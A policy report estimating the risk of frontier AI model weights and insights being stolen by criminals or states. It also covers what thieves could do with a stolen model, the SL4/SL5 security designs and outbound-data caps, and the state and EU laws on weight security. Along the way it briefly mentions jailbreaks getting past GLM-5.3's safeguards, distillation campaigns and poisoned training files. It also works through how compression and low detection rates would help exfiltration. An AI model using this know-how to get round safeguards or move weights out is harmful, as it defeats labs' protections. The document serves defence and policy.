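The estimate for states starts from the November 2024 poll, which implies at least 13% a year if the typical participant was right. It should be higher to the extent that models have become more valuable since then, and because Anthropic still does not claim to stop the best-equipped states. But a state that gets caught faces diplomatic consequences, and Banerjee notes that it might get only one chance before the labs tighten their security. Chinese companies can also get much of what they want by distillation, at less risk. The estimate of 15% is a compromise between these considerations, and someone with access to classified intelligence could reasonably arrive at a very different one.

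Insights are much more likely to get out than weights. Between 2022 and 2026 there were three publicly known cases in which someone with no proven link to a state took confidential technical material from one of these labs: Ding's files, the OpenAI forum and OpenAI's code repositories. If one in three such cases becomes public, there were about nine in those five years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is a little over 80%. Some of the material may not have been valuable, but some insights will also have been lost through conversations and job changes, which nobody would record as break-ins.

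To estimate the chance of theft by a state, we need to know how many people are passing on secrets. At the January 2025 workshop, participants put the chance of at least one foreign spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers in an American government project at 51%, even if the project had selected its staff to avoid this. At the same rate, the chance of at least one among the 1,000 or so people with broad access at a leading lab is 97%. The true figure could be higher, because labs vet their staff less strictly than a secret government project would.

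The labs and the American agencies have already reported campaigns to copy models' answers, so there is little need to forecast whether such copying will happen. It remains uncertain whether the Chinese state directs any of these campaigns.

If criminals and states act independently, the estimates for weights imply about a 19% chance of a theft in the next year and about 47% by the end of 2029. The low ends of both ranges give 17% by then, and the high ends give 75%. All of these figures are based on a constant yearly risk, so they are too low if the models gain value faster than the labs improve their security.

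The chance that the public hears about a theft is much smaller. Suppose that 80% of criminal thefts become public but only 10% of thefts by states do. The chance of a publicly known theft is then about 5% in the next year and 15% by the end of 2029. Criminals would commit nearly three quarters of the publicly known thefts, even though states would commit three quarters of all thefts. On average, nine thefts by states would stay secret before one became public. A government that waited for a confirmed case before acting against state thieves would therefore probably act very late.

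## Estimating what a thief could do with a stolen model

How much a late government response matters depends on what the thief does with the model in the meantime. A stolen model is useless without computers to run it, and anyone can download open-weight models that are only some months behind the best closed ones. The harm from a theft is therefore the damage the thief does with the stolen model beyond what they could have done with the best model available without stealing.

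### Running the stolen file

AI chips have to hold a model's weights in memory while running it. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, two terabytes of weights fill ten chips, and the text the model is working on takes up a few more. Two eight-chip servers would therefore be enough to run one copy. At an assumed rent of $5 an hour per chip, they would cost about $700,000 a year, which is within the $1 million that RAND allows for an operation by a crime syndicate. That setup couldn't serve millions of customers, but a thief wouldn't need that much capacity to use the model to break into a bank's computers.

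Hacking with a frontier model is cheap. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's tests of models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 at Anthropic's prices, so $1 million would buy nearly 12,000 runs. The simulated network had no active defenders, so attacks on real companies would fail more often, but inference costs would not prevent them.

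The thief also needs the architecture and people who can get the model running. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that these were "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. A team that already runs large open-weight models has most of the skills. If the lab's design is unusual, the team may have to write its own software to run the model, unless it also stole the lab's code. Banerjee thinks anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the lab's algorithmic secrets too.

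### What different thieves would want it for

A state with large computing resources could run thousands of copies of a stolen model to hack, sort intercepted messages and do AI research. China is the obvious candidate, although it has far less computing power than the United States, partly because of American export controls on chips. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

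That shortage limits how much a stolen model could speed up AI research, the use that worries many people most, because researchers also have to wait for experiments, which need chips of their own. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster. If experiments take up half the time and the model speeds up only the other half, research as a whole becomes about 1.7 times faster, since 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/5) ≈ 1.7. A year's work would then take about seven months. That is still a large gain, but a country with fewer chips would probably spend more time waiting for experiments and so gain less.

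A state without large computing resources could not do much AI research with the model or offer it to its whole economy. It could still rent or buy a few dozen servers and run the model on them for spying, surveillance and attacks on selected targets. Such a state may gain more from stolen weights than from copying the model's answers, because it lacks the engineers and chips to train a good model on those answers.

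A criminal group would mainly want help with fraud and hacking, and free models already provide a good deal of it. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. Criminals willing to wait may not even need servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less.

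A commercial rival has the staff and chips to run the model but could not safely sell it. Banerjee points out that a lab can train its model to give a particular response to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any product it suspects. The rival would do better to use the model in-house to write code or produce training data for its own models. It would learn the architecture from the weights but little about how the lab had trained them, unless the lab had trained the model on internal documents, in which case the rival could ask the model about them.

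### Why a theft could be grave

Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much a thief would gain by running a model without the lab's controls. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. But if the results are roughly right, a closed model's safeguards currently stop a lot of misuse, and a theft would remove them.

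A theft also gives defenders less time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers had no comparable model, which gave the defenders a head start. A thief who copied Mythos Preview that month could have looked for the same vulnerabilities while the defenders were still fixing them.

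The labs now hold cryptographic discoveries as well as software flaws, as the NSA's December warning showed. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected systems, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had published theoretical results that lowered its confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the newest encryption. The agencies did not make clear whether they meant those results, and the NSA left its lattice-based standards unchanged, so outsiders can't tell how serious the undisclosed discoveries are.

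A thief could steal such a discovery without taking the model that made it, but a thief who took the model could also use it to try to break other codes and keep the results secret. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they have the means. Faisal writes that an adversary with the same discoveries could in theory unlock huge amounts of sensitive Western data. Better encryption protects future messages but not those an adversary has already stored, and American agencies have until 2035 to finish switching to it. A cryptographic discovery stolen in 2026 could therefore stay useful long after the model that made it was out of date.

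### Why the harm may be limited

Most uses of a stolen model lose value as the lab and its competitors release better models, because the thief's copy stays the same. Nevo told Rodriguez in 2024 that this mattered for competition between countries but much less for misuse. If a model can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so after the lab has released a better one.

Nevo is right about that, but it is equally true of an open-weight model with the same abilities. If such a model comes out four months after the theft, the theft has brought the danger forward by four months. Nevo also said that stealing a model might advance an attacker by years. That estimate now looks too high for most uses, because the attacker could download a model that is only months behind.

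This argument assumes that the thief steals once and that developers keep releasing their models' weights. A thief with lasting access to a lab could copy each new model and never fall behind. Developers may also stop releasing the weights of their most dangerous models. Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If such delays grew from weeks to years, a stolen copy would keep its advantage for much longer.

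Distillation makes theft less attractive to anyone able to train a model. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the 16 billion tokens estimated earlier for the campaigns against Anthropic would cost $400,000. RAND allows $10 million for a standard operation by a leading state, which might fail. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that distilled copies are no longer always worse than the original, and gives GLM-5.1's hacking abilities as an example. But distillation does not work on a model the lab keeps to itself, or for answers the lab's filters block.

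### How many months a theft would hand over

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by asking how long ago a closed model first matched the score of today's best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a gap of 93 days on 3 December 2026, using an index of general ability. The gap was 64 days when the open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

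Other tests give longer gaps. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind at hacking. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to real work. But some of the difference may come from testers running open models through outside providers, which they often do to keep their questions secret, because the providers' copies may be faulty.

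All these figures are backward-looking, but a thief who takes today's best model wants to know how long open-weight models will need to catch up with it. This can be estimated from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete and finds open models 4.4 months behind. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the gap is 0.8 doublings. For open models it doubles every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would need only about 3.1 months to catch up. However, *How far behind are open models* found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, in which case catching up would take longer than the backward-looking figure suggests.

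The thief's lead over people using open-weight models is then

lead = gap − age − delay

where the gap is the time from the closed model's release until an open-weight model matches it, the age is how long the model has been out when the thief starts copying, and the delay is the time needed to move the file and get it running. For a model the lab has not yet released, the age is negative. The table assumes a delay of one month.

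| When the copying starts | Gap of 3 months | Gap of 7 months | Gap of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months after release | No lead | 4 months | 7 months |
| On the day of release | 2 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Three months before release | 5 months | 9 months | 12 months |

Stealing a model that has been on sale for a while gains the thief almost nothing for general work. For hacking, a thief who copies the model on the day of release gets a lead of about half a year over the models they could otherwise use. Each month of delay before the thief can run the model shortens that lead by a month. If the model was seven months ahead at release and a limit on outgoing data stretched the transfer to six months, a thief who started on the day of release would have a lead of at most one month, even if the model ran as soon as the copy was complete.

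We can apply this to Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April 2026, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and the two-week wait put the release of its weights at about 28 August, 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced. Fasano and colleagues treat the two models as comparable. If they were equally good at hacking, a thief who copied Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and needed a month to set it up would have been ahead for a little under four months. But if Barry's six to seven months count back from GLM-5.3's release, GLM-5.3 matched only the closed models of about February, and the thief's lead would have lasted beyond August.

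A model that the lab never releases would give a longer lead, because the thief can take it as soon as training ends and competitors can't distill it to speed up their own work. It is unclear how much preventing distillation adds to the lead. Mythos Preview was not on general sale, yet Anthropic thought a model with similar abilities had arrived within five months. Z.ai may have benefited from Fable 5, a closely related model that Anthropic had begun selling by June. Without such a model to learn from, competitors would have to rely on their own research, and the lead could well exceed a year.

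These leads are relative to people who use open-weight models. A Chinese lab with good unreleased models would gain less, and a lab already at the frontier might gain only a few weeks.

### What better weight security is worth

The expected yearly loss is the yearly chance of a theft multiplied by the lead in months and the harm per month. With the 15% chance estimated for theft by a state, a six-month lead and an invented harm of $1 billion a month, the expected loss is $900 million a year. A measure that halved the chance would be worth $450 million a year, or $150 million if the lead were two months. Much of the disagreement about weight security is about the length of the lead. People who expect open-weight models to stay close behind have good reason to spend less on guarding a model already on sale.

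Nobody has measured the harm per month, and it probably varies enormously between models. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that most deaths from AI will probably come from much more powerful systems that can do all human intellectual work. It also argues that publishing today's weights can reduce that danger by helping safety research and making the public more aware of AI. A copy that a government steals and keeps secret brings neither benefit. If the more powerful systems are the main danger, the strongest reason to improve security now is that it takes years to build, and labs will need it before they train such a system.

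The formula also underestimates harm that continues after the lead has ended. If an open-weight model with the same abilities is released six months later, a state that stole the original would still have the messages it had decrypted and the progress it had made in AI research. A lab that counted only the months of lead would therefore spend too little on protecting a model that can break codes or speed up research.

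## Building protection that could stop a state

A lab that trains a model able to break codes or automate AI research needs SL4 or SL5 security to keep it from a foreign intelligence service. Nobody has built SL5 yet. The most detailed plan since RAND's 2024 study comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators. The group published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026.

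### What SL4 and SL5 add to SL3

RAND starts from the number of zero-days an attacker has. Monitoring software and a second line of defence may stop an attacker with two, but an intelligence service with 50 can use a fresh one on each obstacle. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it would hold after all the others had failed. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. The benefit is smaller if the layers share a weakness, such as an administrator with keys to several of them.

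At SL4, the lab keeps its weights on dedicated machines in a room it shares with no other organisation. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and staff keep phones and laptops well away from the machines. The security team has about 100 people, at least ten of whom have worked against or alongside state hackers, and it can overrule developers and managers. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these conditions. That is a problem for a company like Anthropic, which also runs its models in cloud companies' data centres.

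SL5 goes much further. Armed guards protect the site, and inspectors check the machines about once a week for drill holes and swapped cables. Nobody works on the system alone, however senior they are. If it breaks down, staff may not connect an outside device to repair it.

A network with no outside connections can't serve customers over the internet. RAND's proposed solution is a sealed device that holds the weights, answers requests and has no function for releasing them. Similar devices already guard the master keys behind secure websites, but RAND knew of none that could run a large AI model. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research to rank what the field most needs, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth in importance. Until someone builds a device that can run a large model, a lab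 could protect an internal model to SL5 but not a model it sells access to.

### The Task Force's design

The draft covers only measures that a lab has to start years in advance, such as those involving buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own research. Such a lab would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to cut the model off from customers. The measures cover networks, buildings, machines, staff and suppliers.

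The lab develops and runs protected models on a network with no connection to the internet. This defends against remote break-ins, because the thief needs a connection both to get in and to get the weights out. The malicious software package that stole login details from OpenAI employees in May 2026 could not have sent them out of such a network.

Attackers can sometimes cross the gap, though, and the lab still needs data from outside. Under the draft, new data first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for hidden attacks and people review what the software flags. Researchers have to wait for this check before using a new dataset or code library that they could otherwise download in minutes. Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate the delay.

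Within this network, the machines that handle the weights sit in separate "Weight Enclaves". Training, fine-tuning, inference and research into a model's inner workings all happen there. The enclaves protect against an attacker who is already on the internal network, perhaps through a researcher's account or a hijacked AI agent. They run only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and hardware caps how fast data can leave them. Experiments written by AI models run outside the enclaves in confined environments, so most automated research can go ahead without a full human review of the code.

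People who study the weights directly would lose the most time. Researchers often explore a model interactively, typing a line of code, looking at the result and typing another. The draft forbids this inside an enclave. RAND noted that popular tools for debugging and studying models give users full access to the weights, which breaks its rules even at SL3. At SL4, RAND suggests waiting at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people can see the change and object. A fault in that code that took five attempts to fix would take at least five days.

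**Buildings.** The Task Force bases its building rules on those for rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell with soundproofing and radio shielding, and staff enter through two interlocking doors that keep anyone from slipping in behind them. Racks that process protected models have their own 100-decibel shielding, which cuts the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion. These measures make it harder to break in, listen through the walls or pick up the faint signals that computers give off.

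These measures also prevent staff from working at home on anything protected. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones have to stay outside, so staff can't hold a video call in the room where they work. An office in another city can join the network only if the lab builds it to the same standard.

The server that hosts an AI chip can normally read data in the chip's memory. The Task Force wants chips that prevent this. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it internally, then encrypt the results before sending them to the server or another chip. An attacker who had taken over the server or tapped a cable would get only encrypted data, and so would a bribed technician at a cloud company. It would then matter much less whether Anthropic counts such people as insiders.

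This technique is called confidential computing. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that it was the next big step, and Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth. But current chips don't fully provide it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host's main processor for part of this protection, and that the makers of commercial chips don't claim their chips can withstand physical attacks. Chips also can't yet stop an attacker from combining several approved operations to leak data. One remedy is to allow only sequences of operations that the lab has checked in advance, but this makes the software harder to write and change. Designers have to include the hardware features before a chip goes into production, so a lab can't add them to chips it has already bought.

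Every job at the lab gets one of five sensitivity levels. Employees at the lowest level have basic background checks and sign a confidentiality agreement. Those at higher levels must report foreign contacts and travel plans, and those at the top accept restrictions on where they work after leaving. Only people at the top level may enter protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present there. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, which the lab can enforce by splitting a cryptographic key between them.

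These rules target insiders. At Dean's assumed rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one spy among 20 people is about 10%, but the chance of at least two is only about 0.4%. Requiring two people therefore helps a great deal if spies are placed at random, but less if an intelligence service that has recruited one person sets out to recruit a colleague. The rule also takes up two people's time for one person's task, and new staff may have to wait for their checks before doing the work they were hired for.

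**Suppliers.** An attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can get around every other protection. The draft asks labs to keep an inventory of suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, inspect critical hardware and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Testing a sample will reveal a fault that all the chips share, but will probably miss an attack that alters only a few. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 had been altered, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time. Inspecting every chip would delay new computing capacity, which labs want as quickly as possible. Using several suppliers would reduce dependence on any one, but labs have little choice of supplier for leading AI chips.

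### How low an outbound cap has to be

The limit on data leaving an enclave is meant to work even if nobody notices the thief. If a model takes up 10 terabytes and can leave at no more than 1.9 megabytes a second, the transfer would take about 60 days. If the lab had a 5% chance of detecting the transfer each day, the chance of the thief going unnoticed throughout would be 0.95^60, or just under 5%.

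If the thief can make the file 16 times smaller, the transfer takes less than four days and the chance of escaping notice rises to about 82%. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that roughly this much compression is feasible on small models. A lab should therefore base its cap on the smallest version of the model that would still be useful to a thief, not on the size of its own file. In this example, it would have to lower the cap to about 0.12 megabytes a second for the transfer to take 60 days again. In 2024, RAND advised labs to assume that the weights were effectively at least ten times smaller than they looked, and preferably to allow for even more compression.

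A 5% daily chance of detection is probably too optimistic against a state. The SolarWinds attackers stayed hidden for 14 months, and at that rate their chance of doing so would have been less than one in a billion. They were not known to be moving terabytes, which would have been easier to spot. But even for model theft, Brown and colleagues assume a detection rate of only 0.1% a day if the thief is careful, so the full 60-day transfer would go unnoticed about 94% of the time. To be safe, the cap has to make the theft pointless even if the lab never detects it.

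Based on the previous section's estimates, a rough target is to make theft take more than ten months from release day. A thief who needs that long gains little over someone who waits for an open-weight model. The table applies several limits to the same 10-terabyte model.

| Limit on outgoing data | Average speed | Time to move the full file | Time if it is 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1.9 MB per second | 2 months | Under 4 days |
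| RAND's SL5 figure, 50 GB a month | 19 KB per second | 17 years | 12.5 months |
| RAND's suggestion for SL4, 5% of the file a year | 16 KB per second | 20 years | 15 months |
| 5% a year of a file assumed to be ten times smaller | 1.6 KB per second | 200 years | 12.5 years |

RAND's headline figures would be just low enough for a model already on sale. They may be too high for a model the lab never releases, because the thief's lead could then exceed a year. The last row leaves a comfortable margin. A lab at SL5 has to meet both the SL4 and SL5 limits. The SL5 limit looks slightly looser for a model of this size, but it counts everything that leaves the isolated network, including storage devices and paper documents. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen a number.

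Caps this low would prevent a lab from selling access to the model from the same site. The 16 billion tokens that three Chinese companies may have copied from Anthropic would be about 72 gigabytes of plain text, which is more than the last row allows in a year. Those tokens were only a small part of what Anthropic's customers received. A lab that uses the model for its own research can manage with much less output. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's long chains of thought inside the enclave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting weaker models outside carry it out.

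Some experts RAND interviewed thought caps on outgoing data would be extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use without stopping thieves. Both views could be right about different labs, because the harm depends on how much data a lab needs to send out.

A cap also becomes less effective as models get smaller, and Dean expected frontier models to begin shrinking after early 2027 as AI systems found more efficient designs. And a cap on a cable doesn't stop someone from carrying a model out on a hard drive. Under the draft, transfers too large for the cap have to travel on encrypted drives, so the lab depends on its guards and the two-person rule to stop any other drives from leaving.

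### What the protection costs

For most labs, the biggest drawback would be slower research. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading American lab worked with the weights in some way in late 2024. RAND's SL3 allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limits on output, 50 to work with them freely on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some experts wanted to cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND expected better-designed interfaces to reduce the conflict between security and research, since many researchers need to run experiments on a model but few need to read its weights.

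No source gives a reliable figure for the slowdown, but even a small slowdown would matter to a company in a close race. If SL5 slowed a lab's research by 10%, the lab would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. At that rate, a three-month lead over a competitor that didn't adopt SL5 would be gone in two and a half years. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview of the problem, labs' security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development. SL5 makes that very difficult. If every lab had to meet the same standard, the loss relative to competitors would largely disappear, which is an argument for a common rule.

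Full-scale SL5 data centres would also be expensive. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, estimates that they would cost tens of billions of dollars. Suppose the security added $20 billion over ten years, or $2 billion a year, and removed the whole 15% yearly risk of theft by a state. If a theft gave the state a six-month lead, the spending would pay for itself only if each month of that lead did more than about $2.2 billion of harm. The spending is hard to justify for a model that open-weight developers will soon match, but easy to justify for one that could break widely used encryption. The true extra cost may be well below $20 billion, because a large data centre is expensive even without special security.

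Nevo would start with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. These would cost much less than a full-scale version and let engineers test the design before anyone paid for one. Labs often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, so they could also use these sites in an emergency to secure a model that turned out to be dangerous.

How much security the money would buy is also uncertain. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the higher levels. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

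### How long it would take

The Task Force wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. No lab has to use it. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) had given the goal as three years, which would mean mid-2028. The group's plans include working prototypes of security measures for whole computing clusters and proposals for joint research with government agencies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

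Dean's forecast for AI 2027 has the leading American lab going from security level 3 (SL3) to SL5 for its model weights in about 12 months. It assumes a top-priority government effort and AI systems that are better than any human at cybersecurity. If such an effort began in December 2026, with the leading labs at or just below SL3, it would finish around the end of 2027. But there is little sign of such an effort. On 30 November 2026, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still urging Washington to treat lab security as a national security responsibility.

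Dean also polled participants at AI security workshops. They broadly agreed that AI companies would probably need government help to reach SL5. They agreed somewhat less that it would take top-priority help and more than six months. These polls were small, but there are independent reasons to involve the government. A company can't search classified records when it vets staff, and it can't test its defences against an intelligence agency's hacking tools. Nevo wants the government to do both, with the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attacking important AI systems every three months to find weak points.

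The estimates of 12 months, 2028 or 2029, and Nevo's "years away" conflict less than they seem to, because some of the work takes much longer than the rest. A lab could change its access rules and retrain its staff in a few months, but chips with the right security features take years to develop, and shielded buildings also need long preparation. A 12-month sprint is plausible only if this slower work is already well advanced when the sprint begins. A lab that doesn't start until it has a model worth protecting at SL5 will therefore have to use or store that model at a lower security level for a long time.

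Even with the six-month switch, a state would have time to steal the model. At a 15% yearly risk, the chance of theft in those six months is about 8%, and it would be higher if foreign services learned what the lab had built and hurried to take it before the switch was finished. A lab could avoid most of this risk by switching to SL5 before training the model, but it would have to accept the slowdown without knowing whether the model would be dangerous.

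### Questions the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough. The draft copies the disclosure form that American officials fill in for a security clearance, but a company can check the answers only against sources legally open to private employers. It may also have trouble screening foreign staff to the same standard, and laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor employees. Closer cooperation with the government might solve some of these problems. Nevo points to the nuclear industry, where federal rules already provide for special screening.

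The draft also lets the company's own security chief certify that a building meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this offers real assurance compared with government accreditation. Anthropic's mistake about its biological filters is one reason to doubt self-certification.

Screening incoming data is another weak point. A file can contain instructions or patterns designed to corrupt a model that reads or trains on it. Thiergart and colleagues say the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They still require screening and ask labs to fund research on better methods. If that research fails, a state could sabotage a protected model through such a file without connecting to the network.

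The draft's other major uncertainty is whether a lab can safely connect distant sites. It allows encrypted links between buildings on the wider SL5 network if they use at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even this would keep out the most capable states. The enclaves themselves may not connect to each other directly, and data too large for the outbound cap has to be moved on an encrypted drive.

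That could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that each site could train separately and swap updates once a day on drives carried by courier. A courier could easily carry 10 terabytes, but each site would work for a day without the others' results, whereas today's training systems usually combine results every few seconds or minutes. Nobody knows how much worse the finished model would be. If the method doesn't work, a lab that wants SL5 will have to fit its largest training runs into a single building and find enough electricity there.

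## Checking what current laws require

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a lab to reach SL5 or any other RAND security level. A February 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risks were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices. California and the EU now have rules in force that cover the security of model weights, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Only the EU's rules come close to setting a minimum standard.

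### California holds labs to their own promises

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its security duty applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It covers the leading American labs but would exclude a start-up that had raised billions from investors and had little revenue.

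Each company must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. One of the ten subjects it must cover is how the company will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Internal parties include disloyal staff. The law defines model weights but not "unreleased", which most naturally means that the company has not published the weights. That would include the weights of a model it sells access to. The ten subjects do not include protecting algorithmic insights.

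SB 53 doesn't specify how strong the protection must be or which attackers it must stop, but the company has to comply with whatever it has published. The 2025 argument between Habryka and Anthropic about the cloud companies' staff was over a voluntary policy. If a company made the same promise in its SB 53 framework and broke it, California's attorney general could take it to court.

This approach works best on labs that make specific promises, so it gives labs a reason to make vague ones. Meta's 2025 policy, for example, was to protect its most dangerous models as far as was technically and commercially practicable, which would be very hard to violate. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

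Nobody inspects the labs' security. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that labs use internally, but SB 53 gives it no power to examine a lab's systems. The state would probably learn of a broken promise from an employee. If staff who work on the risk of serious incidents have good reason to believe that their employer is breaking the law, SB 53 protects them when they tell the attorney general. This would probably cover an engineer who guards the weights, but not a contractor, because legislators removed contractors from these protections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

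The penalty for breaking the framework is at most $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. If a lab could save $20 million by leaving out a security measure, and there were a one-in-ten chance that the state would find out and impose the full penalty, the expected penalty for a single violation would be $100,000. The law alone would give the lab no financial reason to pay for the measure, though the risk of bad publicity might.

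### Thefts that a lab can keep to itself

Under SB 53, a company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law lists theft of weights as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", but a theft would probably also count if it led to a catastrophe as the law defines one, such as an unsupervised AI cyberattack that did more than $1 billion of damage.

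An intelligence service that used a stolen model to sort intercepted messages would cause no death or injury by doing so. A lab that discovered the theft could therefore keep it from California without breaking the state's reporting law. If labs detected half of all thefts, and one detected theft in 20 led to an injury traceable to the model, labs would have to report one theft in 40 to California.

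California's legislators narrowed the reporting duty on purpose. One change to the bill, according to the Assembly's analysis, limited some types of incident to those that cause harm. New York's RAISE Act originally went further. Its 2025 version treated unauthorised access to weights as a reportable sign of possible critical harm, even if no one had been injured, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. New York then narrowed the duty by amending the Act to use California's wording. A narrow duty spares labs from reporting every suspicious login, but legislators could have achieved that by requiring a report only when someone has copied the weights.

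New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is somewhat stricter than California's law. It has the same thresholds and the same wording on model weights, but companies have to describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law will also have a dedicated regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services funded by the large developers. The department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, and the act lets it write rules as needed, a broad power that California did not give its own agency. The department could use this power to specify what a detailed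 description of weight security must contain. It is less clear that it could require particular measures, since the act requires companies to describe their security but sets no level of protection.

Both state laws may be short-lived. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine says these two could be prime targets. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so both laws will stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. Pillsbury reported in June that members of both parties in Congress had circulated a draft that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

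### Europe names a minimum attacker

The EU's AI Act covers any company, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" on the European market. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires these companies to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115* mentions "model theft" and suggests "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, though this one gives the EU some basis for asking how a lab protects its insights.

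The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, clarifies the word "adequate" in the EU AI Act, which would mean little without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

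A company that signs the code must write a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, whom the code defines as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing cyberattack tools. This definition is almost exactly the same as RAND's OC3. The goal must also cover insiders and "other expected threat actors", taking into account what the company's models can do.

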